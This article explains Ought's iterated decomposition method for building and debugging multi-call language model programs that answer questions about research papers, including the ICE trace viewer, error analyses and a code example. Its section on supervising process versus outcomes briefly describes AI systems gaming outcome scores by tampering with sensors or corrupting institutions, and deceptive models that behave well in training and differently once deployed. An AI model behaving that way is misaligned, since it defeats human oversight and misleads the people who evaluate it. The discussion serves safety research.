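# Iterated decomposition: building and repairing language model programs by inspecting their steps

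## What iterated decomposition is and why Ought developed it

Iterated decomposition is a method for building and debugging programs that answer a hard question by calling a language model several times. A developer splits the question into smaller ones, writes ordinary code that puts each one to the model and combines the replies, and runs the code on cases with known answers. When the final answer is wrong, the developer reads the intermediate replies to find the step that failed, repairs it and runs the program again. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought, a small nonprofit research lab, described the method in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) and applied it to three kinds of question about scientific papers. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, from 53% to 70% and from 38% to 69%.

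Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a medical study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the people running the study knew who was getting the real treatment. In a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought sketched how a program might split that question up. In slightly different words, the split looks like this:

- Did the participants know which treatment they were getting?
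  - Did the study use a placebo (a dummy treatment)?
    - Which paragraphs of the paper have to do with placebos?
      - Does this paragraph say there was a placebo?
  - Could participants tell whether they were in the placebo group?
- Did the researchers know who was getting what?

The question about a single paragraph is easy. A model can answer it with a confidence level and supporting phrases, and a person can quickly check the result. If the program wrongly concludes that a study had no placebo, the developer can check whether the model picked the wrong paragraphs or misread the right ones. This kind of code is called a *language model program*. The way it splits the task is its *decomposition*, and each part is a *subtask*.

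### Ought and its research assistant

Ought's stated mission was to automate and scale open-ended reasoning. In the spring of 2022 it had eight people, relied on grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, and worked on a single project, an AI research assistant called Elicit (Ought, 2022). About 1,500 people a month were using Elicit when Ought set out its plans that April, and by August Ought put the figure at roughly 10,000.

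A language model predicts text. In an essay for an OECD report, Byun and Stuhlmüller, both of Ought, give an example in which OpenAI's model GPT-3, given the words "The dog chased the", assigned a probability of 12% to "cat" coming next and 6% to "man". Many tasks can be framed as text prediction, including question answering. But GPT-3's direct answers came without sources and were sometimes made up, so researchers had no way to judge whether to believe them. Ought therefore built Elicit from separate tasks familiar from literature reviews, such as searching, summarising and extracting key details, and used language models for many of them.

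In the version of Elicit that Ought documented in April 2022, a user typed a question and Elicit fetched the titles and abstracts of up to 1,000 papers from the database Semantic Scholar. Two models, one after the other, ranked the papers by relevance. A version of GPT-3 that Ought had trained on about 2,000 examples then wrote what the abstract of each of the top eight papers implied about the question. Ought told users to think of the output as 80–90% accurate.

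All of this used only abstracts. Details such as the composition of a placebo or the number of participants who dropped out often appear only deeper in the paper, so Ought planned to use full texts next. This was difficult with the models of the time. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the main model in Reppert and colleagues' experiments, could handle 4,096 tokens, including both prompt and answer. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word, so the limit was about 3,000 words. A full research paper generally did not fit. Answering a question from one therefore required a program with at least two steps, one to find the relevant paragraphs and one to answer from them.

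(Elicit outlived this arrangement. In September 2023 Ought (2023) spun it off as a public benefit corporation and transferred most of its own staff to the new company.)

### Factored cognition

Ought had been interested in splitting up questions since at least 2018, before Elicit. The lab called this *factored cognition*, which means breaking a sophisticated piece of reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks.

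Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a page on the project, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. If you had 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, you could look things up and do some sums, but you could not learn an unfamiliar field of physics. You could clearly do more if, during those 15 minutes, you could hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get the answer at once. Each of these 100 assistants could then have 100 assistants of their own, which adds 10,000 workers, and so on. No worker ever thinks for longer than 15 minutes, and most don't know the original question. The thought experiment is about what such a hierarchy could and could not work out.

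Nobody can settle that by thought alone, since it depends on whether hard thinking can be split into parts that make sense without seeing the whole problem. Ought was particularly interested because, if people reason in small, explicit actions, a machine learning system can learn to imitate each action, and a computer can then repeat it as often as a problem needs. This is a central part of iterated distillation and amplification, the researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for building capable AI systems that still do what people want.

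In Ought's early experiments, people played the assistants. In one experiment, relay programming, participants collaborated on programming puzzles. In a later one, Ought (2020) showed each participant a single step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. The combined verdicts exposed some invalid arguments, but participants disagreed so widely that the results depended heavily on the formula used to combine their answers.

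Ought judged that by August 2022 language models were barely capable enough to replace crowd workers. This was still a large practical change, because a developer could now run a decomposition as software, make hundreds of model calls at a time, and look at every reply.

### Supervising steps or supervising results

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Ought published in April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained most fully why the lab wanted to build systems this way. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. As Ought defines it, a process-based system relies on a breakdown of the task that humans can understand, and people supervise the individual reasoning steps. An outcome-based system relies on end-to-end optimization, in which a training procedure adjusts the whole system at once so that its final results score well.

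A question-answering system can be outcome-based or process-based. In the outcome-based version, a developer trains one neural network to turn questions into answers, perhaps with a built-in search component trained along with it. In the process-based version, the developer trains separate networks to turn a question into web searches, pick relevant extracts from the results, and condense a long answer into a short one. Each network learns from human examples of its task or from human feedback on it. OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, was a hybrid. It followed much the same steps but learned to search in ways that led to highly rated final answers.

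A system can have separate components without being process-based. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its three networks maps a state and an action to the next state, as a model of the world would. But training tunes all three networks together to win games, so that network doesn't have to represent the board in a way a person could read.

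Ought had two reasons for preferring process. The first is that it works where nobody can observe outcomes. A company can find out within minutes whether a video kept people watching and train a system on that signal, but nobody can collect the same kind of data on the thirty-year consequences of a policy. For such tasks, people can only judge an answer beforehand by judging the reasoning behind it. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched many similar telescopes do it.

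The other reason is that a system trained without an outcome measure can't game one. No score for "good results" can fully separate results that are good from results that look good to whoever is scoring, and training pushes a system toward high scores by whatever route is easiest. With a weak system the gap may be harmless. Stuhlmüller and Byun worried that for much stronger systems, the easiest route might be to tamper with the sensors or corrupt the institutions that produce the score. Reppert and colleagues add that a model could be deceptive, behaving well during training while hiding what it is able to do, then behaving differently once in use.

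The argument about gaming is weaker than it looks, because each step in a language model program is a call to a model trained end to end. A participant in the August 2022 session asked why the submodels wouldn't have the same problem as the whole. Ought replied that the submodels could be smaller, which leaves less room for hidden scheming, and that their tasks could be narrower, which makes it easier to gather feedback and probe for failures. Ought conceded that it did not expect to avoid end-to-end training altogether, but argued that using less of it would still help. This claim to reduce the risk is much more modest than "safety by construction," the phrase Stuhlmüller and Byun had used in April.

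Researchers at Ought were not confident that process-based systems would prevail over end-to-end training. In April 2022, they wrote that process-based systems were ahead because most software used little machine learning and used it for small, well-understood steps. But in computer vision and language processing, researchers had started with structured systems and then seen end-to-end training outperform them. Anyone with a working decomposition can raise its overall score by training all the parts together, but the parts then gradually lose the meanings that made them readable.

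Stuhlmüller and Byun suggested that a process-based system might resist by having one part review every proposed change and reject any that left a component without a clear job of its own. A reader of the version Ought posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, doubted this and asked why the people maintaining the system would add such a rule while under pressure to improve the overall score. The reader thought cost was a likelier defence, since a developer can reuse a general-purpose vision component in many products and spread the expense of training it. Stuhlmüller and Byun had themselves admitted that their mechanism was the narrower of the two attractions.

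Nine months later, Reppert and colleagues forecast more bluntly that outcome-based training would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance unless somebody built infrastructure that let process supervision scale. In a sample of earlier work, they found a fast-growing number of new decompositions and training techniques, but only a few tools and workflows for building real systems. One study they reviewed, by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, directly compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers for mathematical word problems. Feedback on steps produced better reasoning but took more human labelling. Iterated decomposition was Ought's attempt at a workflow that would make the process-based approach practical.

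### Where the method sits, and its five steps

People use "process supervision" to mean many different things, so Reppert and colleagues include a taxonomy. The table shows the parts most relevant here and where their own case studies fit.

| Question | Possible answers | Ought's case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the steps? | The developer, the end user, the model, or a mixture | The developer, with occasional choices by the model |
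| What do the steps add? | More context, outside tools, several lines of reasoning | Mostly better use of a long text, sometimes several lines of reasoning |
| Who supervises the steps? | The developer, the user, or a model | The developer |
| What is the supervision for? | Improving the program, catching errors during a run, deciding whether to trust an answer, or training the model | Improving the program |
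| Does the supervisor know the right answer? | Yes or no | Always yes |

The taxonomy also covers whether the answer depends on the visible reasoning. If a model writes its reasoning and answer in a single call, nobody can verify that the answer depended on the reasoning. But if one call writes the reasoning and a second must answer from that text, with no other information that would let it solve the task, then the reasoning helped produce the answer. Splitting a program into separate calls makes this arrangement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

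The final row of the table shows a difference between the case studies and the argument for process supervision. Stuhlmüller and Byun's leading examples were tasks with no answer key, but Ought's developers had an answer key for every paper and used it both to find failures and to decide whether a repair had worked. In that sense they relied on outcomes throughout, although a person made the changes rather than a training procedure. The case studies therefore test whether a developer can find and fix faults by reading the steps. They don't answer the harder question of whether reading the steps would be enough when nobody knows the answer.

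The loop itself has five steps:

1. Write a minimal program. For the placebo question, this might find the most relevant section of the paper and then answer from it.
2. Run the program on a set of papers that come with *gold standard answers*, meaning correct answers that people have written out.
3. Score the program's answers against these, by hand or with the help of a language model.
4. For the answers that are wrong, read what went into each subtask and what came out, until the faulty one turns up.
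5. Repair that subtask. The developer can split it further, give the model more of the paper to read, have it reason step by step, or just reword the prompt.

The developer then returns to step 2 and repeats the process until the program performs well or the time and computing budget run out. The fourth step is laborious because a single run can involve hundreds or thousands of calls. For this step, Ought wrote the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source library that records the function calls in a run, with their inputs and outputs, and displays this record, called an *execution trace*, in a browser. Ought (2022) announced ICE in October 2022 with a tutorial on writing such programs, which the lab also called "recipes", hoping others would build them too.

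## Choosing the task, collecting correct answers and writing the first program

### Choosing a question

In its early experiments on factored cognition, Ought had to decide whether people should reason about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. In August 2022, Ought said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism for splitting it up. When an experiment failed, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the mechanism didn't work or would have worked on a simpler task. Their findings also depended so much on assumptions about the task that they seemed unlikely to apply to a real product.

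Elicit made choosing tasks easier, because Ought could take questions that Elicit's users already had. Many of these users worked in biomedicine, psychology or experimental economics, where much of the evidence comes from randomized controlled trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. Reviewers have to judge how strong each trial's evidence is, and according to Ought this took up a big part of researchers' time. Two of the tasks that Reppert and colleagues chose are parts of that judgement. They added a third to see whether their repairs would work in another field.

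The placebo task is to determine whether a trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Reppert and colleagues define a placebo as anything the control group receives that mimics the treatment but lacks its active ingredient. In one example, the treatment is the antibiotic azithromycin, which children swallow as a liquid. The correct description of the placebo is the same liquid without the antibiotic, in an identical bottle.

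Ought picked this task partly because it was easy. The lab wanted to try decomposition where it was likely to succeed and see what still went wrong. Researchers who used a placebo nearly always said so in their papers, but the word alone could mislead. In one trial, the control group was on a waiting list, and the researchers used the word "placebo" only to list the lack of one as a limitation. Describing the placebo could also require combining several passages. In another trial, the researchers wrote that some participants took a "daily placebo", but a reader had to find a separate passage, about which treatment participants thought they were getting, to learn that these people couldn't tell it from the drug.

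The participant flow task is about what happened to the people in a trial. Medical researchers usually show this with a CONSORT diagram, which follows participants from enrolment to final analysis. In Ought's experience, only about half of recent trials came with one, and the diagrams were very often incomplete. A program that drew the missing diagrams would be valuable, but Reppert and colleagues chose a smaller task. Their program had to name the experiments in a paper and the *trial arms* in each, meaning the groups of participants who receive the same treatment. For each arm, it then had to describe *adherence*, or how far participants followed their assigned treatment. Adherence matters because a drug can seem to have little effect when people didn't take it.

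Adherence is the hardest of these because researchers often don't report it. The test papers contained information about it for only 56 of 135 arms, so for most arms the correct answer was that the paper didn't mention it. Reporting standards have since become stricter. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains each item on the updated CONSORT checklist, which has a new item on how a trial actually delivered its treatments, including whether participants adhered to them.

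For the third task, Reppert and colleagues used QASPER, a public dataset of questions about papers on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. To make it, Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021, *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*) had 25 regular readers of such papers write questions after seeing only the title and abstract, and a separate group of 51 answer them from the full text. The dataset contains 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers. Some questions, such as which datasets the researchers used, would suit almost any paper in the field, but in a sample of 200, two thirds made sense only for the paper they were written about. About a tenth of the questions have no answer in the paper. Reppert and colleagues tested their programs on 100 questions, leaving out any that required a table or figure.

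### Writing the answer key

QASPER came with correct answers, but Ought had to write its own for the two medical tasks. Two workers on the data-labelling platform Surge independently wrote what they thought was the correct answer. A trusted worker at Ought then reviewed both answers and settled the final version. Sometimes this worker accepted what the Surge workers had written, but more often it needed substantial changes.

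One reader per question isn't enough to get reliable answers. Dasigi and colleagues checked every answer to 100 QASPER questions that several people had answered. They judged only 76% of the answers correct, even though the people who wrote them had passed a qualification exam or extra training. But 98 of the 100 questions had at least one correct answer, so someone who compares several answers usually has a good one to start from.

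Some answers also require knowledge that isn't in the paper. In one study, participants drank alcohol and watched a documentary while their blood alcohol rose. Ought's gold standard answer was that adherence was probably 100%, because the study lasted two hours and began immediately after randomization. A reader who knew less about trials might reasonably have written "not mentioned".

Ought's developers kept correcting the key whenever they noticed a mistake while scoring. This made the key more accurate, but it also meant that the programs' answers influenced which entries the developers rechecked.

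A developer needs two sets of papers with correct answers, one to read closely while repairing the program and another, the *held-out test set*, to use only for scoring. Without the test set, the developer could easily keep adjusting a prompt until it fits a few dozen familiar papers and mistake that for a better program.

### What to score, and how

Reppert and colleagues scored the placebo task by trial rather than by paper. Some papers report several trials, and one may be blinded while another isn't, so the question "did this paper use a placebo?" may have no single correct answer. They count 61 trials in the 47 papers in their test set, but their results cover only 48 trials for the first part of the task and 20 for the description.

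Adherence needs to be assessed for each arm of a trial, because the total can hide uneven losses. Reppert and colleagues quote a trial that compared a supplement of lemon verbena and omega-3 with a placebo. Of its 45 participants, 14 dropped out, including 10 of the 22 on the placebo but only 4 of the 23 on the supplement. With losses that uneven, the people who remain in the two groups may no longer be comparable. Hopewell and colleagues also ask researchers to report losses for each group.

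The next step is to decide what counts as correct. Answers about experiments and arms are fairly simple to score, since the scorer can check that they include everything in the gold standard and nothing else. Reppert and colleagues required placebo descriptions to be reasonably accurate and complete, and scored them only for trials that had a placebo. If the program had already concluded that such a trial had no placebo, its description automatically counted as wrong, so one mistake could lower the scores for both detecting and describing placebos. Adherence answers are short narratives, so reasonable people can disagree about whether one matches the gold standard.

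For QASPER, Dasigi and colleagues had used an automatic score called F1, which measures how many words two answers share. Let P be the share of words in the program's answer that also appear in the expert's answer, and R the share of words in the expert's answer that also appear in the program's. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 1 when the two answers use exactly the same words and 0 when they have none in common. A computer can calculate it instantly for thousands of answers, but the score can be badly misleading about whether two answers mean the same thing. Reppert and colleagues give the example of an expert who answers "yes" and a program that answers "true", which gets an F1 of 0. A wrong answer can also get a high score. If the expert writes "49 of 63 participants completed treatment" and the program writes "49 of 63 participants abandoned treatment", five of the six words match, so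 F1 is 0.83 even though the answers have opposite meanings.

Even people who know the field don't score well on F1. When Dasigi and colleagues compared their annotators' answers with each other, the average F1 was about 0.61. Reppert and colleagues instead judged whether each answer meant the same as the expert's. They also reported F1 but didn't try to improve it. The disadvantage of judging by meaning is that someone has to read every answer each time the program changes.

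### The select-then-generate baseline

Reppert and colleagues' first program was the one Elicit already used to answer questions about papers. They call it the *select-then-generate baseline*. It picks the paragraph most likely to contain the answer (*selection*), then writes an answer from that paragraph (*generation*).

For selection, Elicit used monoT5, a model for ranking search results. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, made it by giving further training to T5, an existing language model. Each training example consisted of a query and a text, followed by the word "Relevant:". The model had to continue with "true" if the text was relevant to the query and "false" if it wasn't. To rank a new text, the program looks at how strongly the model favours each of these two words and ignores all others. If the model's raw scores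 for "true" and "false" are t and f, the probability that the text is relevant is

e^t / (e^t + e^f)

Elicit did this for every paragraph in the paper, with the user's question as the query, and kept the paragraph with the highest probability. The words "true" and "false" are mostly just labels. Nogueira and colleagues also trained a version to write "apple" for relevant texts and "orange" for irrelevant ones, and with the full training data it ranked texts about as well.

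The training data consisted of about 500,000 pairs of a web search query and a relevant passage, with an average of one relevant passage per query. Questions about scientific papers often need more than one. Dasigi and colleagues found that 55.5% of the QASPER answers based only on text drew on more than one paragraph. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), which counts questions instead of answers and drops the unusable ones, puts the share at 43%, with an average of 2.1 passages per question. For these questions, even a perfect ranker that returns only one paragraph will usually leave out part of the evidence.

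To generate an answer, Elicit gave text-davinci-002 the paper's title, the top paragraph and the question, and asked for one phrase or sentence. The answer was supposed to include everything in the excerpt that was relevant to the question, and nothing that the excerpt didn't support. Elicit also warned the model that the excerpt might mention other papers, and told it to answer about this one. If the model couldn't answer, it was supposed to write "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt".

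This last instruction is useful because a model that has to answer from the wrong paragraph may make something up. But when selection picks the wrong paragraph, the model may answer "not mentioned" even though the paper gives the answer elsewhere. The placebo key treats "no placebo" and "placebo not mentioned" as one category, so this mistake can look like a finding that the trial had no placebo.

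Starting with a crude program makes errors easier to find, because a two-step program has only two places to look when an answer is wrong. If the first version has fifteen steps, the developer has to search all of them and can't tell which were worth including. Starting simple also guards against splitting up tasks unnecessarily. In the August 2022 session, Ought said it sometimes worried that it might overuse decomposition, since that was the idea the lab had set out to study. With a simple program to compare against, a developer can see whether an extra step raises the score and drop it if it doesn't. This baseline was also already part of Elicit, so beating it meant giving users better answers than they were getting.

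A developer starting today could begin with an even simpler program, a single call containing the whole paper and the question, and add selection only if that call doesn't answer well enough. The model would need to accept enough text to fit the paper. Dasigi and colleagues calculated that 16,000 tokens were enough to hold 99% of the QASPER papers in full.

### Writing the program

*Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), the tutorial that came with ICE, starts with a program that prints a greeting and works up to programs in which models debate each other or check an argument step by step.

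ICE separates the *recipe*, which splits a task into subtasks, from the *agent*, which carries out individual subtasks such as completing a text or choosing between given options. According to the documentation (Ought, *Interactive Composition Explorer*, 2022), a recipe should split the task so that if a person did each subtask well, without seeing the others, the overall answer would be good. Agents have no memory of earlier subtasks and aren't told which recipe is calling them, so everything they need has to be in the prompt, where the developer can read it.

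An agent can be a language model or a person. In ICE's "machine" mode, a model answers every prompt. In "human" mode, the developer reads the prompts on screen and types the answers. In "augmented" mode, ICE fills in the model's answer and the developer can change it. Human mode is a good test of a recipe. If a careful person answers every prompt well and the final answer is still wrong, the decomposition is at fault, and a better model probably won't help.

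The separation also makes it easier to replace the model, which is now necessary. A *PSA* on OpenAI's developer forum listed text-davinci-002 among the models that would go offline on 4 January 2024. Nobody can run Ought's programs exactly as the lab did, but a developer can keep a recipe and connect it to a newer model.

Most functions in a recipe are *asynchronous*, so while one function waits for a model to reply, the computer can run others. If a paper has 80 paragraphs and each call takes a second, asking about them one after another takes 80 seconds, but asking about them all at once might take only a second or two. ICE also automatically records the asynchronous functions in the program's file. It skips ordinary functions, on the assumption that they are too simple and fast to be worth recording. The easiest way for a developer to get a step into the execution trace is therefore to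 make it asynchronous.

The program below is a shortened and slightly altered version of one in the tutorial. It works much like Elicit's baseline, except that the language model also does the ranking and the program keeps three paragraphs instead of one.

```python
from ice.paper import Paper
from ice.recipe import recipe
from ice.utils import map_async

async def relevance(paragraph, question):
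    prompt = f"Excerpt: {paragraph}\nDoes it answer '{question}'? Yes or No?\nReply:"
    probs, _ = await recipe.agent().classify(prompt=prompt, choices=(" Yes", " No"))
    return probs.get(" Yes", 0.0)

async def answer_from_paper(paper: Paper, question: str):
    scores = await map_async(paper.paragraphs, lambda p: relevance(p, question))
    ranked = sorted(zip(scores, paper.paragraphs), key=lambda pair: pair[0], reverse=True)
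    excerpts = "\n\n".join(str(p) for score, p in ranked[:3])
    prompt = f"{excerpts}\n\nUsing only this text, answer '{question}' or say 'Not mentioned'.\nReply:"
    return await recipe.agent().complete(prompt=prompt, stop="\n")

recipe.main(answer_from_paper)
```

The three `import` lines load the parts of ICE that read papers, run recipes and make calls in parallel. ICE turns a PDF into a list of paragraphs and stores each paragraph as a list of sentences with the section it came from.

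The function `relevance` handles a single paragraph:

- The `prompt` line puts the paragraph and the question into a short yes-or-no question.
- The `probs` line sends this to an agent. `classify` returns a probability for each permitted answer, and `await` makes the function pause until the reply arrives.
- The `return` line passes back the probability of "Yes", or zero if there isn't one.

The function `answer_from_paper` runs the whole program:

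- The `scores` line uses `map_async` to call `relevance` on every paragraph at the same time.
- The `ranked` line pairs each paragraph with its score and sorts the pairs from highest to lowest.
- The `excerpts` line joins the three best paragraphs into one text.
- The second `prompt` line asks the question about that text, with "Not mentioned" as a way out.
- The `return` line gets the answer with `complete`, which lets the model write freely until it starts a new line.

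The last line of the program sets `answer_from_paper` as the starting point and turns on the recording. For a paper with 80 paragraphs, a run makes 81 model calls, 80 for selection and one for generation.

Stuhlmüller and colleagues ran the original program on a trial that gave antibiotics to young children in sub-Saharan Africa, with the question of what the study population was. The model gave the first paragraph about a 2% probability of answering this question. No score printed in the tutorial is higher than 47%, so a program that kept only paragraphs scoring above 50% would have rejected all those paragraphs. Ranking avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

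In Ought's *Answering given paragraphs*, the chapter with the complete program, the answer is "children 1 to 59 months of age who weighed at least 38". It breaks off in the middle of the weight, apparently because the call allowed only a short reply. A developer would fix that by changing the call's settings, not the prompt. The top-ranked paragraph described how the researchers had selected communities for the trial and contained no ages or weights, so the answer probably came from one of the other two paragraphs. If the program had kept only the top paragraph, as Elicit did, it would probably have missed the children's ages.

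## Reading the trace to find the step that failed

### What ICE records

The prompts in an 81-call run are together longer than the paper, so a developer needs a way to find the few calls that matter without reading the rest.

For each call, ICE stores the function's source code, inputs and output. If the function calls a model, the inputs include the full prompt and the model's settings. To record an asynchronous function defined outside the program's own file, the developer puts a decorator (a one-line label) above it. The developer can also have ICE store any other value, such as the relevance score of each paragraph.

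Reppert and colleagues describe three views of this record. A tree lists the calls in the order they ran, with each call nested under the one that made it. A table lists calls alongside their stored values, and the developer can sort and filter it, for example to see which paragraphs scored highest. A detail pane shows everything ICE stored about the call the developer clicks.

The tree is good for following a single answer back to its source, but it becomes hard to read when it has hundreds of branches. Ought's *ICE UI guide* (2023) describes a menu that lists every function in the run and how many times each one ran. When the developer picks a function, ICE highlights its calls in yellow. One button then opens the branches that contain those calls, and another hides unrelated branches. Ought warns that opening all these branches "can easily lead to an overwhelming state", so there is also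 a button to collapse everything.

The prompt is usually the most useful part of the detail pane because it contains everything the model had to work with. If the developer wraps the prompt in a small function called `F`, ICE colours the parts that the program filled in, such as the question and the paragraph, so that they stand out from the fixed wording. This makes it easy to spot an empty excerpt or a paragraph from the wrong part of the paper.

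### From a wrong answer to the faulty call

The developer starts with the wrong final answer and works backwards, comparing each call's output with its prompt. If the prompt was sound but the output is wrong, that call failed. If the output is reasonable but the prompt contained a mistake or lacked something important, the developer next checks whatever produced the prompt.

In a small example from Stuhlmüller and colleagues, Beth bakes "4x 2 dozen batches" of cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The expected answer is 6 cookies each, because four times two dozen is 96. Their program, which makes one call to write out the reasoning and another to write a short answer from it, answered 12.

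The prompt for the short answer contained reasoning that ended in 12 and an instruction to use it, so the short-answer call worked as intended. The prompt for the reasoning contained only the question, which was enough to solve the problem, so the mistake was in the reasoning call. The model wrote that there were 4 × 2 = 8 batches of 24 cookies each, which made 192 cookies, or 12 per person.

Stuhlmüller and colleagues place the error in the line that gives each batch 24 cookies, but that line is wrong only because of the one before it. Four batches of 24 make 96 cookies, and so do eight batches of 12. The model applied the factor of 2 twice, so correcting either line would fix the answer. The trace shows which call failed, but no single line within that call is the faulty one.

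For a select-then-generate program, working through the calls comes down to three questions:

1. Did selection find the passage that contains the answer?
2. If so, did generation draw the right answer from it?
3. If so, did the answer have the form and level of detail that the user wanted?

It makes sense to ask them in this order because, if the selected paragraph doesn't contain the answer, rewording the generation prompt can only help by encouraging the model to guess.

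To check selection, the developer has to know where in the paper the answer is. An answer key is therefore much more useful if its writer also marks the supporting passages. Reppert and colleagues had marked passages for participant flow, so they could measure directly how often a program picked the right paragraphs.

### The placebo errors

The baseline misclassified 14 of the 48 trials in the placebo test. All 14 had a placebo that the program missed. Only 20 trials had one, so the baseline detected just 6. Its accuracy was still 71%, because it was right about all 28 trials without a placebo. A program that always answered "no placebo" would have scored 58%.

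If the errors are all misses, that already suggests the program failed at selecting evidence. A program that misread its evidence at random would probably produce false positives too.

The traces confirmed this. In all 14 trials, the selection step missed the passage that most clearly stated that there was a placebo. In 10 of them, it found no evidence of a placebo. In the other 4, it found a partial mention, but the generation step still failed to conclude that there was a placebo.

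In one example, a trial of vitamin C infusions for patients with sepsis and severe respiratory failure, the selection step picked a passage about the trial's 46 secondary outcomes, most of which did not differ significantly between "the vitamin c group and the placebo group". The description of the placebo was elsewhere in the trial's paper, which reported that 84 patients received vitamin C in a 5% dextrose solution and 83 received the dextrose solution alone. A developer who opened the generation call would see the passage about outcomes in the prompt and know that selection had missed the placebo description.

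But generation also contributed to the error. A person who read that paragraph would conclude from the words "placebo group" that the trial had a placebo, even without knowing what the placebo contained. Better selection would give the model clearer evidence, but the developer might also need to change how the model handles indirect evidence.

The baseline also failed to describe 15 of the 20 placebos. In 14 of those 15 cases, it never attempted a description because it had already misclassified the trial. Reppert and colleagues checked whether an attempt could have succeeded and found that the selection step had missed the necessary passages in all 14. Correcting only the yes-or-no answer would therefore have left those descriptions wrong.

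### The adherence errors and oracle selection

On the adherence task, the baseline got 64 of 135 answers wrong. The table shows how Reppert and colleagues classified these errors, with an example of each type.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| False negative | 51 | The program answered "not mentioned", but the paper reported that surgeons had performed 52 of 53 planned operations |
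| False positive | 6 | The program reported that 149 children entered the study and that follow-up lasted two years, but the paper had no information about adherence |
| Invented information | 4 | The program answered that the participants had kept to their treatment, but one had dropped out over compliance |
| Missing information | 3 | The program reported good compliance but left out the average intake of about 400 kcal a day |
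| Irrelevant information | 1 | The program listed three men who had dropped out, but only one had done so over compliance |

(The numbers add up to 65, so Reppert and colleagues may have counted one answer twice.)

The papers contained adherence information for only 56 arms, and the baseline missed it for 51 of them. Nearly all the baseline's correct answers were "not mentioned". A program that always gave that answer would have scored 59%, higher than the baseline's 53%.

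Reppert and colleagues traced all 51 false negatives to the selection step. In each case, the top-ranked paragraph didn't mention adherence for the arm in question, so "not mentioned" was the correct output from the generation step. A developer might therefore expect better selection to fix all 51.

They tested this with *oracle selection*, which means supplying the correct paragraphs by hand and leaving generation unchanged. Accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, or from about 71 correct answers to about 104. With a gain of 33 answers, at least 18 of the 51 must have stayed wrong, unless the correct paragraphs also made some right answers wrong.

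Selection was the first step to fail in 80% of the errors, but perfect selection removed only about half of them. The traces couldn't have revealed this, because they only showed what generation did with the paragraphs it received. When selection failed, they couldn't show whether generation would also have failed with the right paragraphs.

Oracle selection raises the baseline from 53% to 77%, so the developer could gain at most about 24 points from better selection alone. The program loses the other 23 points even when it is given the right paragraphs. Ought worked on selection first, but the result also showed that generation would need repairs.

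The 77% is an estimate of the ceiling, not a strict limit. It applies to one model with one generation prompt, and it rises if the developer improves either. A slightly larger selection may also help more than the marked paragraphs alone. On the task of naming trial arms, Reppert and colleagues often found that a paragraph listed the arms but not the trial they belonged to or how the experiment worked. A program that also picked the preceding paragraph might do better than the oracle.

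More often, the generation step had the facts, but it was unclear what kind of answer the expert wanted. Some papers stated that adherence was generally good and then gave figures, and the model repeated only the general statement. The paper supports such an answer, so a developer has to compare it with the expert's answer to notice that the figures are missing. Ought later dealt with this by putting worked examples in the prompt.

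A developer can run a similar test on almost any step by using ICE's augmented mode to correct the output of one suspect call, then letting the rest of the program continue. If the final answer is now right, no later step needed fixing for this paper. If it is still wrong, the program has at least one more fault.

### How a trace can mislead

A step can look sensible but contribute nothing. Ought's final placebo program looked for a placebo in two ways. One branch identified the trial's arms and checked whether any was a placebo, and the other checked each paragraph separately. The program then combined the results.

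Reppert and colleagues show a simplified run on the azithromycin trial. The branch that looked at arms correctly identified and described the azithromycin and placebo arms. The program then checked whether participants could tell which arm they were in, and the model answered yes, even though the placebo came in an identical bottle. That answer changed the branch's conclusion to "unclear". The other branch found the placebo, so the final answer was still correct.

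The same thing happened every time the arms branch tentatively identified a placebo. Almost all of the program's improvement over the baseline came from the paragraph branch. Reppert and colleagues found this by reviewing traces in ICE, but a developer who only opened traces after wrong answers could easily have missed it, because the paragraph branch kept compensating for the mistake. Reading some traces of correct answers is therefore useful too. A more direct check is to remove a step, run the program again and see whether the score falls.

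Small samples are another problem. After Reppert and colleagues trained a new model to select adherence passages, only nine failures remained in their development papers. The model had missed the marked passages in six of them (67%). A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 30% to 93%, which is a good reason to look at selection again but can't establish that selection caused most of the failures. The finding that selection caused 51 out of 51 false negatives is much firmer, even though several arms can come from the same paper and fail for the same reason.

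The published error counts for both baselines match the scores on the held-out test sets. A developer who studies those errors before choosing repairs can no longer treat the papers in those sets as held out.

### ICE today and newer viewers

Ought demonstrated ICE as a beta tool in September 2022, using the placebo program as an example, and released it the following month. The *ought-ice* page on piwheels, a Python package index, lists version 0.5.0, from 22 February 2023, as the newest release. When Elicit became a separate company in September 2023, Ought's board expected the lab's operations to be minimal for the next few years.

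The code is still public, and work on it hasn't stopped completely. In February 2026, SourcePulse's activity page for the project, *ice by oughtinc*, showed a change about a month old. But Ought specifies Python 3.9, 3.10 or 3.11 in its instructions and warns that any part of the interface may change. A developer starting now has many alternatives, including a commercial viewer from Weights & Biases with a similar sortable table and call tree.

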